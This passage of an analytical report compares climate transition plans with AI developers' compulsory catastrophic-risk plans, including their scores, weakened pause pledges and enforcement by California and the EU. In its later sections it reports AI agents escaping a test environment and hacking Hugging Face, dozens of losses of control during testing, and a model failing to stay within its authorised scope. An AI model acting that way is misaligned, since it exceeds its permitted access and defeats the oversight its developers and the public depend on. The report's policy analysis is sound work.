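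Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues studied the same programme and also found mixed results. Companies in the programme reduced their carbon intensity significantly more than other companies did, but they did not reduce their absolute emissions significantly more. A company can lower its carbon intensity without lowering its emissions if it grows while becoming more efficient, as Tarn Cement did in the earlier example of a per-tonne target.

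According to both the British and American studies, compulsory disclosure can lead to emissions cuts of several per cent at the sites or companies that report. Those cuts are small compared with Tarn's target of halving its emissions in ten years. Both laws covered past emissions, which a company can count, and didn't require a plan for future cuts. The studies therefore can't show whether a company would intend to carry out a compulsory plan.

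### French companies that had to write a plan

Grenelle II, a French law of 2010, is a closer parallel to compulsory AI risk plans. It requires companies with more than 500 employees to report their emissions and the actions they plan to take to reduce them. The first reports were due by the end of 2012, with updates required every three years at first and later every four.

Bourveau, Garel and Romec (*Mandatory Carbon Disclosure*, 2024) examined how 2,124 companies responded to a carbon disclosure requirement between 2014 and 2021. They excluded listed companies, which investors already press to publish such information, so their results are closer to the effect of the legal duty alone.

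Only 1,137 of the companies (about 53%) filed any reports. Most should have filed at least two in that period, but those that filed averaged about 1.4. Larger and older companies were more likely to comply, while companies in carbon-intensive industries, whose plans mattered most, were less likely to.

Companies that broke the law faced no financial penalty until an amendment of December 2015 introduced a fine of €1,500, which is probably less than a large company spends on preparing a proper report. The maximum rose to €10,000 in 2019, or €20,000 for repeated breaches, and these limits rose to €50,000 and €100,000 in 2023. The researchers found no evidence that the agency in charge or the courts actively enforced the duty during the years they studied.

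Among the companies that did file, nearly all had something they could call a plan:

| Content of the reports | Share |
|---|---|
| Target for cutting Scope 1 and 2 emissions | 96% |
| Action plan for Scope 1 | 97% |
| Action plan for Scope 3 | 36% |
| Method used to calculate Scope 1 emissions | 52% |
| Date by which the plan should be carried out | 17% |
| Scientific method behind the target | 9% |
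| External audit | 2% |

Three-quarters of the Scope 1 action plans contained no numbers. Such a plan might say that the company will train drivers to use less fuel and replace old boilers, without saying how many boilers or how much fuel. If the same proportion holds for companies as for plans, only about 13% of the companies the law covered produced a Scope 1 plan with any figures in it (0.53 × 0.97 × 0.25).

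The French case is the clearest example in the climate record of what critics predict for AI developers. The government required plans, and most companies either ignored the duty or produced a document too vague to check. But the cause may have been weak implementation rather than insincerity. Companies had little guidance on how to estimate their emissions, nobody enforced the rules, and the reports were published on an agency website that few investors or customers visit. With serious inspection, the same law might have produced better plans.

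Among companies that filed at least twice, those that had forecast larger emissions cuts later reported larger ones, and the reported cuts were greater where the action plan contained figures. Bourveau and colleagues advise caution because very few companies filed twice, and those were probably already committed to reducing emissions. The reported cuts also rest on the companies' own figures, and hardly any companies mentioned an audit. The result supports asking for numbers in a plan, because they help readers identify the more serious companies, but it doesn't show that a law requiring numbers would make the other companies serious.

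### Why regulators require planning at all

A regulator that wants Tarn to release less mercury from its kilns could order it to install a particular filter. It could also limit how much mercury Tarn releases and let the company decide how to comply. Or it could require Tarn to find out where the mercury comes from, set its own goals and write a plan for meeting them. Scholars call this last approach management-based regulation. Bennear (2007) explains in *Are management-based regulations effective?* that it prescribes neither the means nor the end.

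Governments and industry bodies have both used the approach to address the risk of accidents at chemical plants. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes a section of the US Clean Air Act and the chemical industry's own programme, Responsible Care. The industry programme requires managers to assess what could go wrong, write an emergency plan, train their staff and inform people living nearby. It does not specify which safety equipment a plant must install or set a limit on accidents.

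Required planning is most useful when the other two approaches, mandating a technology and limiting releases, are difficult. If 200 factories all use different processes, a rule requiring one type of filter will suit only some of them. A limit on releases works only if the regulator can measure them at a reasonable cost, and for rare accidents, the regulator would learn that a plant was unsafe only after a disaster. A planning duty uses what managers know about their own plant and may lead them to find problems they had never looked for.

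This approach is a poor fit for carbon dioxide from a cement kiln, because Tarn's emissions are fairly easy to measure and a government could simply limit or tax them. It is a much better fit for severe risks from AI models, because developers know far more about their models than a regulator does and nobody can yet measure the risk directly.

Required planning is most attractive where managers know more than the regulator and the regulator can't measure results, but these conditions also make it easy to abuse. A manager can set a goal that the plant would have met anyway, and the regulator can't easily tell whether the plan reduced the risk.

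Planning is also more likely to work when it reveals measures that benefit the company. Suppose a review finds that one of Tarn's plants loses €200,000 worth of solvent a year through leaking valves that would cost €50,000 to replace. Tarn's managers would want to replace them, and the law would have helped just by requiring the review. If the only remedy were a €20 million rebuild with no savings, the duty to plan would give them no reason to go ahead.

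### State laws on toxic chemicals

Bennear's study is the closest test of whether a duty to plan changes conduct. During the 1990s, 14 US states required factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production and plan how to reduce pollution. Bennear found that these factories reduced their toxic releases by more than factories in states without the requirement, and were more likely to change their production so that it created less waste.

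States chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may have been stricter about pollution in other ways or had voters who cared more about it. Comparing changes over time accounts for fixed differences between states, but not for growing ones. Still, the result is evidence that compulsory plans can produce more than paperwork. Unlike the French study, which looked at what companies wrote in their plans, this study measured what factories released.

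*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also studied state pollution-prevention programmes, along with the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. It found strong evidence that such measures can affect pollution, including a significant effect of the federal act on toxic releases.

Both studies depend on factories' self-reported figures, a problem that climate researchers avoided by using verified data. A version of the second study, published under the same title, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can check them.

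A factory might release 100 tonnes of a chemical a year but report only 70, because it has never looked for leaks. A new law makes it carry out a proper review. It fixes some leaks, which cuts its releases to 90 tonnes, and reports that figure. The published record now shows a rise of 20 tonnes, although pollution has fallen by 10. A less honest factory could keep releasing 100 tonnes and report 60, which would look like a cut of 10 tonnes. An apparent improvement under a planning law is therefore convincing only if someone has measured the releases independently or at least inspected the records.

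### Where compulsion changed conduct

A legal duty did not guarantee that companies would even file a document. The British law required the company's board to approve the report and its auditor to review it, and directors could be fined for recklessness. In France, nearly half of the companies ignored their duty for years with few consequences. Enforcement may not be the only reason for the difference, because only the British companies were listed. In the American study, too, plants with listed owners cut their emission rates by more than other plants did. Investors who read the figures may have mattered as much as penalties.

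Assurance has had a narrow effect. Every statement that EFRAG reviewed had been assured, but most of the plans in the first review were still short on detail. An assurer can confirm that Tarn has described its plan accurately, including the lack of a budget for the capture unit, without having to judge whether the plan is any good. Assurance is more useful for emissions figures, because errors in them are easier to spot.

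The laws with measured effects on conduct all concerned things that companies could count, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide or toxic chemicals. Managers could see their own company's figure and expect outsiders to compare it with other companies' figures. The American power plants show that a countable outcome isn't enough if a company can move its activity where nobody counts it. An AI developer could do the same if it had to report on its public models but not on those it used internally.

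None of these studies has tested whether companies that must publish a full climate transition plan cut their emissions more than similar companies without that duty. The EU repealed its duty to adopt and carry out a plan before it applied to any company. The remaining disclosure rules could provide a partial test, because some countries wrote them into national law later than others. Researchers could compare large listed companies in the two groups of countries, using verified emissions from the trading system as Downar and colleagues did. They would need several years of data to see whether any cuts lasted longer than the two years seen in Britain.

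## Assessments of AI developers' published risk plans

California and the European Union now require large AI developers to write risk plans. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must write, implement and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and review it at least once a year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their plan to the EU's AI Office. The office has had the power to enforce the Act against these providers since 2 August 2026. New York's RAISE Act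 takes effect in January 2027, and an Illinois law, SB 315, will require audits from 2028.

Most of the plans assessors have graded date from before these duties applied or from the first months afterwards, so the grades are mainly evidence of what developers promise voluntarily.

### Twelve plans scored on 65 criteria

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, have done the most detailed grading. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the plans of 12 companies that had pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Six other companies had made the same pledge but had not published a plan.

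The researchers adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a plan scored 0% if it did not mention the subject, 50% if it gave decent information but left important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

Anthropic's plan scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI's at 33%. Eight of the 12 plans scored 20% or less, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%.

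| Area | Median | Highest score | Score if a company copied the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

These percentages are low partly because the standard is high. The researchers call it aspirational, and the industries they took it from have had decades to develop their methods. But the scores are averages, so a plan that lacks one item still gets credit for the others, whereas CDP counts only companies that meet every indicator.

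Judging by the last column, most companies could write a much better plan by borrowing from one another, though this is probably harder than the scores make it look. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) scored best. A company whose models are not yet dangerous can easily promise strict controls because it may never have to apply them, a possibility the researchers also raise.

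The study mainly tests whether plans are complete. A developer could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model before release. The researchers read only the plans, so a company with good internal practices but a thin plan would score badly. SaferAI also helped to write the plan of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. The paper discloses this, but that ranking still deserves less weight.

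### Limits without numbers

According to the study, a company writing a complete plan first states how much risk it will accept. It then picks a measurable sign of danger and the standard its safeguards must meet once a model shows that sign.

For example, a hypothetical developer might accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its model helps cause an attack that kills 1,000 people. If the model could solve half of a set of expert hacking tasks, the developer would have to show that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around its safeguards succeed. If it couldn't show this, it would stop work on the model until it could. An outsider could check both the test results and the decision to continue or stop.

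None of the 12 plans comes close to this:

| Element | Scores across the 12 plans |
|---|---|
| A risk limit that combines severity and probability | None above 10% |
| A measurable standard for safeguards against misuse | None above 10% |
| A process for finding unknown kinds of risk | Nine at 0%, none above 10% |
| Safeguards against losing control of a model | Median 6%, highest 30% |
| An executive responsible for risk | Median 0%, highest 75% |
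| Internal audit | Seven at 0%, highest 50% |
| A commitment to stop if safeguards fall short | Four at 50%, eight at 25% or below |
| Rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model | Ten at 50% or above |

OpenAI's plan treats harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars. It gives no probability above which OpenAI would consider the risk of such harm unacceptable. An annual chance of 1% and one of 0.001%, a thousandfold difference, could both be compatible with the plan.

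Most companies also describe danger signs in words such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to an attacker counts as meaningful. OpenAI is a partial exception. Its threshold for AI that improves itself is a full model generation of progress in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

The plans' weakest measures for reducing risk are those against a loss of control. Most plans describe research directions here rather than safeguards, which may be honest, since nobody yet knows which methods will work. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

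Companies score higher where they can copy established practice. Amazon scored 74% for protecting its models from theft, with nearly three pages on its security systems, including the names of the encryption standards. Six companies scored 75% for their rules on who decides whether a model goes ahead and on what basis. Anthropic and G42 each scored 90% for procedures that let employees report concerns.

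Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance and risk analysis score low for different reasons. Banks and nuclear operators have used risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so AI developers could adopt them now. But perhaps nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe. If so, companies could fill the gaps in governance sooner than they could set the missing risk limits.

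Some companies committed to outside checks, but none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. G42 scored 90% for committing to annual external audits. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual third-party reviews, which cover only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the procedures reduced the risk.

### What companies promise to do when a model becomes dangerous

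Each of the four plans that scored 50% for a commitment to stop had a gap. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Anthropic committed more firmly to pausing training than to holding back a release. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Meta's commitment applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply if a rival's model could already do the same harm.

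Several companies had similar clauses about competitors. Suppose two developers each promise to add no more than 10% to the risk that the other's model already poses. If the first releases a model with a risk of 100 units, the second can release one with 110, and the first can then release one with 121. Both have kept their promises, but the risk has risen by 21%. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues against fixed limits because it says they could put careful companies at a disadvantage if competitors continued with weaker safeguards. Both concerns are reasonable, and a common limit for all developers would address them, but no company can impose one by itself.

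### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses more than the companies' published risk plans. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected public evidence and company survey answers up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grades in three of the six areas.

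| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

The leading companies did much better on sharing information than on "existential safety", meaning their preparations for AI systems powerful enough to threaten humanity. The reviewers also found that published plans sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Stelling and colleagues found largely the same.

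The five companies in both gradings rank in the same order, except that Stelling and colleagues put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would agree at least this closely about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders). The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because both groups of assessors read some of the same documents. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference over Meta to their narrower focus. Meta's plan contained more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind did better in assessments that also considered its research and other publications.

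The two groups can also judge the same arrangement differently. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews evidence about dangerous models and advises the company's leaders. The index's reviewers were concerned with whether the advisory group has any power, and recommended that OpenAI prevent its leaders from overriding it.

Neither assessment covers resources in much detail. The SaferAI study's four areas don't include funding, which is one of the weakest parts of climate plans. Anthropic's plan makes an executive responsible for allocating sufficient resources, but this doesn't show how many people or how much computing time its safety work receives. The index's reviewers reported no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

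The index called for Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish full safety plans. A company that has not published a plan may still have one, because the EU code requires signatories to give their plans to the AI Office but not necessarily to publish them.

According to the Future of Life Institute, four of the eight companies graded in its winter 2025 edition received a lower overall grade in the next edition, in summer 2026, and one received a higher grade. This is weak evidence of a decline. Reviewers choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The panel also includes the head of a group that campaigns for AI regulation, so although her expertise may be relevant, the panel is not a neutral auditor.

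### Keeping promises and rewriting them

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on public evidence that they had fulfilled the commitments they made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all scored at least 60%.

OpenAI's 83% on the White House commitments is compatible with its 33% from Stelling and colleagues, because a company can do well at keeping vague promises while its plan lacks the firm ones a nuclear operator would make. The White House commitments were often so vague that it was unclear what would satisfy them, and nobody had set up a way to monitor them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies' follow-through on voluntary commitments inconsistent. Companies had done most on measures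 such as watermarking AI-generated content and least on protecting their models from theft.

xAI provides an example of a company breaking a specific promise. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the document of test results that its plan had promised, Stelling and colleagues report. Its draft plan had also contained specific capability thresholds, some of which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber tests. The final plan, published a month after the release, left those thresholds out. The timing looks bad, though it does not establish why xAI removed them.

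Google DeepMind also made its plan less precise in 2025. An earlier version had set a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version removed the figure and allowed the company to justify releasing a model by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind clearly explained its changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had learned that the old thresholds were badly chosen or wanted more freedom.

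Anthropic's February 2026 revision was more open and more consequential. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Stelling and colleagues, who graded the previous version, note that Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change.

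Anthropic had already said in its earlier plan that it might lower its own requirements if a rival built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The argument has some force, since a pause by one company does little for safety if its rivals keep going, but if every company reasons this way, none of them will stop.

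The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's report suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place. Companies have weakened climate targets too, but an AI developer can rewrite its pledge within months of making it.

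### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 is evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back a model. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of the two cyber capability levels in its plan. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

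On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. It had said that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

In the version of its plan that Stelling and colleagues graded, OpenAI promised to halt further development at critical thresholds. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the partial pause kept this promise, because that depends on when Astra crossed the threshold and whether the new controls were good enough, and OpenAI judged both. The plan does seem to have influenced what happened, since the company used the plan's terms to describe its concern.

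In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Giving up a planned launch costs money, so the decision is stronger evidence of restraint than a written pledge.

It is weaker evidence that the risk plan caused the restraint. In July, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company's systems, and regulators were already investigating. Even without a plan, OpenAI would have had good commercial and legal reasons to avoid another incident. Outsiders also hear only about the pauses that companies or journalists disclose, and they would not know if a developer had quietly released a model despite poor test results.

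### Enforcement up to December 2026

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case is not a straightforward test of SB 53.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments, when in fact it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the state proved this, it would show both a misleading claim and decoupling, the gap between policy and conduct that researchers have found hard to observe in climate plans. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

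No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI said that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The older laws may suit the state better than SB 53. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish the required documents, makes materially false statements about its compliance or fails to report an incident. Stelling and colleagues add that a developer can face a fine for violating its own plan, though it is legally unclear what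 would count as a violation. Violations are harder to prove if the plan says only that the developer "may" pause, rather than that it "will".

The maximum fines in the EU are much larger, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A $1 million penalty would be about 0.005% of that turnover.

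The EU has so far only requested information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026, less than a month after its powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that one set covered model safety and security, evaluations by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how closely the office is examining risk plans.

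On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

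Some lawyers also argue that the EU's AI Act applies only to models already on the market, whereas the incidents happened during testing. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, replied that the rules do not apply to the test phase itself but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the courts accept this, the EU could act after an escape but might have little power to require better containment beforehand. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

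The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating. In mid-October it issued civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the agency also asked for some of the companies' marketing materials.

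The FTC is interested in marketing and California claims deception, which suggests that these cases may be decided, as the climate rulings were, on what companies told the public rather than on how good their plans are.

### Why the grades can't yet predict conduct

Researchers testing whether better plans make AI safer would have very few companies to study. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies, only five of which were leading developers, whereas CDP receives answers from more than 20,000.

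A simple comparison of plan scores with disclosed incidents could give the wrong answer. Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest-scoring plans, and both have disclosed serious incidents. But they also build some of the most capable models, which can do more damage when something goes wrong, and they have published more about their tests than most rivals. Researchers would need to compare companies with similar models, and there may be only two or three at any time.

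Developers also revise their plans so often that grades soon go out of date. Stelling and colleagues graded a plan that Anthropic replaced before they had finished writing up their assessment. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents escaped. Its reviewers had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, which was a poor guide to what happened next. Their written advice was more relevant, since the reviewers had urged the company to evaluate the risks of using models internally before doing so widely.

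The biggest obstacle to assessing AI developers' risk plans is the lack of an agreed outcome to measure, equivalent to tonnes of carbon dioxide for climate plans. Incident counts are the nearest substitute, but they depend on how hard a company looks for incidents. If one developer detects eight of its 10 incidents and another detects four of its 40, the second would report half as many despite having four times as many. Investigators would have to examine each company's testing and monitoring before using its incident count to judge its plan.

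## What the climate record predicts for compulsory AI risk plans

Critics who expect compulsory AI risk plans to lead to safety-washing are arguing by analogy with corporate climate plans. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Most climate transition plans have not been credible.
2. The causes were weak outside checks, commercial pressure and distant deadlines.
3. The same causes affect AI risk plans.
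4. Compulsory AI risk plans will therefore tend towards safety-washing.

Writers who compare the two fields have made parts of this argument, but the four steps are a reconstruction. The steps are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each of the first three had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three were true would be only about half (0.8³ = 0.51). The conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

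### Testing the argument step by step

Whether most climate plans lacked credibility depends on whether credibility means completeness, ambition or delivery. There is strong evidence that most plans were incomplete, especially about money. They tended to leave out how the company would pay for the expensive parts, and only 2% of the companies in TPI's sample had aligned their capital spending with their long-term targets. The evidence on ambition is mixed. The evidence on delivery is mostly positive, because about 60% of the companies studied met their targets for 2020 and few are known to have missed them, though nearly a third left no outcome on record and some of the targets were probably easy.

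Each of the three proposed causes fits some cases. French companies ignored a planning duty that nobody enforced, BP weakened its plan after oil and gas became more profitable, and cement makers promised far more for 2050 than for 2027/28. But none of the climate studies separates their effects, and some companies were also waiting for infrastructure or technology that did not exist. Tarn Cement, for example, was waiting for a pipeline. AI developers have a similar problem with loss of control, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work.

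Commercial pressure on AI developers has affected the laws as well as the plans. The technology industry lobbied against SB 53, California's law on AI risk plans, and legislators weakened it, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The EU similarly repealed its requirement that companies adopt a climate plan but kept the disclosure rules, as the law firm Linklaters notes.

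California also has a financial stake in the AI industry. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an estimate that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This dependence did not stop the attorney general from suing OpenAI.

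Outside checks on AI plans are limited, though stronger than they were in France. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report certain safety incidents (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A developer's plan must also address the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the developer need not commission an audit (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). The law did not cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, called that gap a mistake.

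Distant deadlines are the one cause of weak climate plans that AI plans don't share. A developer's strictest promises apply once a model passes a danger threshold, which may be only months away, so its managers can't leave the hardest work to their successors, as managers with 2050 climate targets can.

Even if AI plans shared all three causes, they would not necessarily be safety-washing. A law can remove some of the causes, for example by requiring inspections. A developer could also publish a weak plan and describe it honestly.

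SB 53 requires developers to follow the plans they publish, which gives them a reason to write vague ones, because a vague promise is harder to break than a firm one. The law may therefore lead to vague plans more often than false ones, much as Canada's greenwashing law led some companies to say less.

An early dispute shows how this could work. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control, and lists safeguards for each tier. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, found no tiers in the documents for OpenAI's next three major releases, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness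 Framework, which the Midas Project says includes no assessment of loss of control.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that the newer document explains how its existing practices meet legal requirements. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally. If it didn't, it wrote a compulsory plan but kept using another one, which would be a clear case of decoupling. At one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

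### Published comparisons of the two fields

The most detailed comparison of climate and AI risk disclosure, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), is more hopeful than the safety-washing argument. In its account, companies first reported on climate voluntarily and inconsistently, and researchers measured what they published. A common framework followed in 2017, and governments later made reporting compulsory. Saeri and colleagues write that companies changed their behaviour once reporting became compulsory, and they place AI risk disclosure at the start of the same path.

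Their evidence for the final stage is the British study that found an 8% cut in emissions. One law on past emissions, with an effect that lasted about two years, is not enough to establish a general pattern. The example also doesn't fit the order they describe, because Britain passed the law in 2013, four years before the common framework.

Their new data are more useful. They examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see whether each acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. Of the largest 100 companies, 32% acknowledged none, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Seventy-one of the largest 100 companies described some measure against AI risks,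 but they rarely said which risk it addressed.

This resembles the climate pattern, in which companies published targets more readily than they explained how they would reach them. But Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a company can manage a risk without mentioning it. Their sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares, so the results are a better guide to large companies in general than to the developers that SB 53 covers.

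*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) proposes adding AI risks to existing disclosure schemes, including CDP's questionnaire. Judging by CDP's record, this could quickly produce a lot of partial information but few complete answers. CDP depends on investors to press companies for answers, which would be harder at developers whose shares are not publicly traded.

Other writers focus on safety-washing itself. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) argues that companies can exaggerate claims about AI, as they can green claims, because outsiders struggle to check technical claims. *Beware safety-washing*, a forum post, warns that such claims confuse the public and even people working on AI safety, as terms lose their meaning and groups lose focus. Another post, *Safetywashing*, points out that greenwashing often brings real benefits. For example, a hotel sign that discourages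 guests from having their towels washed probably helps the environment slightly, whatever the hotel's motive. By the same reasoning, a developer that writes a risk plan for show might still run more tests as a result.

*Safety Washing*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, uses the term differently, to mean that current tests tend to overestimate how safe language models are. If it is right, a developer could report its test results honestly and still mislead the public, and an auditor who relied on the same tests would also overestimate the model's safety.

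### Six predictions that could fail

The table uses the climate record to make predictions, up to the end of 2029, about developers covered by compulsory planning laws. The predictions and confidence levels are inferred from the evidence, and no source states them in this form. "High" confidence means a chance of about 90%, "medium" about 65% and "low" about 55%.

| Climate finding | Prediction for AI | AI evidence so far | Confidence |
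|---|---|---|---|
| About 53% of French companies filed a report under a law that nobody enforced | Nearly every covered developer publishes a plan | 12 companies that had pledged to publish a plan had done so by late 2025; several others had not | High |
| Companies disclose board oversight far more often than funding | Plans cover governance more fully than money and stopping rules | Rules for approving models score well; commitments to stop score badly; little evidence on money | Medium |
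| Under 1% of companies with plans meet all of CDP's indicators | Few plans meet every criterion | The best of 12 plans scored 34% | High |
| BP and large banks weakened their targets, though most companies kept theirs | Developers weaken commitments as competition grows | Four leading developers weakened or dropped pledges to pause | Medium |
| Courts ruled on what TotalEnergies and Santos had said | Enforcement reaches public statements before the substance of plans | California alleges both deception and dangerous conduct | Medium |
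| Assured EU plans still lacked detail, but verified emissions data were more reliable | Outside checks improve plans more than publication alone | No comparison yet | Low |

The prediction about publication would be wrong if two or more covered developers had no public plan at the end of the period. Regulators and campaigners can easily spot a missing plan when a law covers so few companies. The prediction applies only to laws that require publication, such as California's, so it doesn't apply to the EU's code.

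The evidence on governance is weaker than the climate parallel suggests. In the grading by Stelling and colleagues, the median score was 20% for governance and 18% for whole plans. The gap is clearer for particular items. Ten of the 12 plans scored at least 50% for their rules on developing or releasing a model, but only four did for a commitment to stop. OpenAI's plan scored 53% for transparency and 33% overall. The prediction would fail if developers published their safety budgets and stopping rules in as much detail as their committees and reporting lines.

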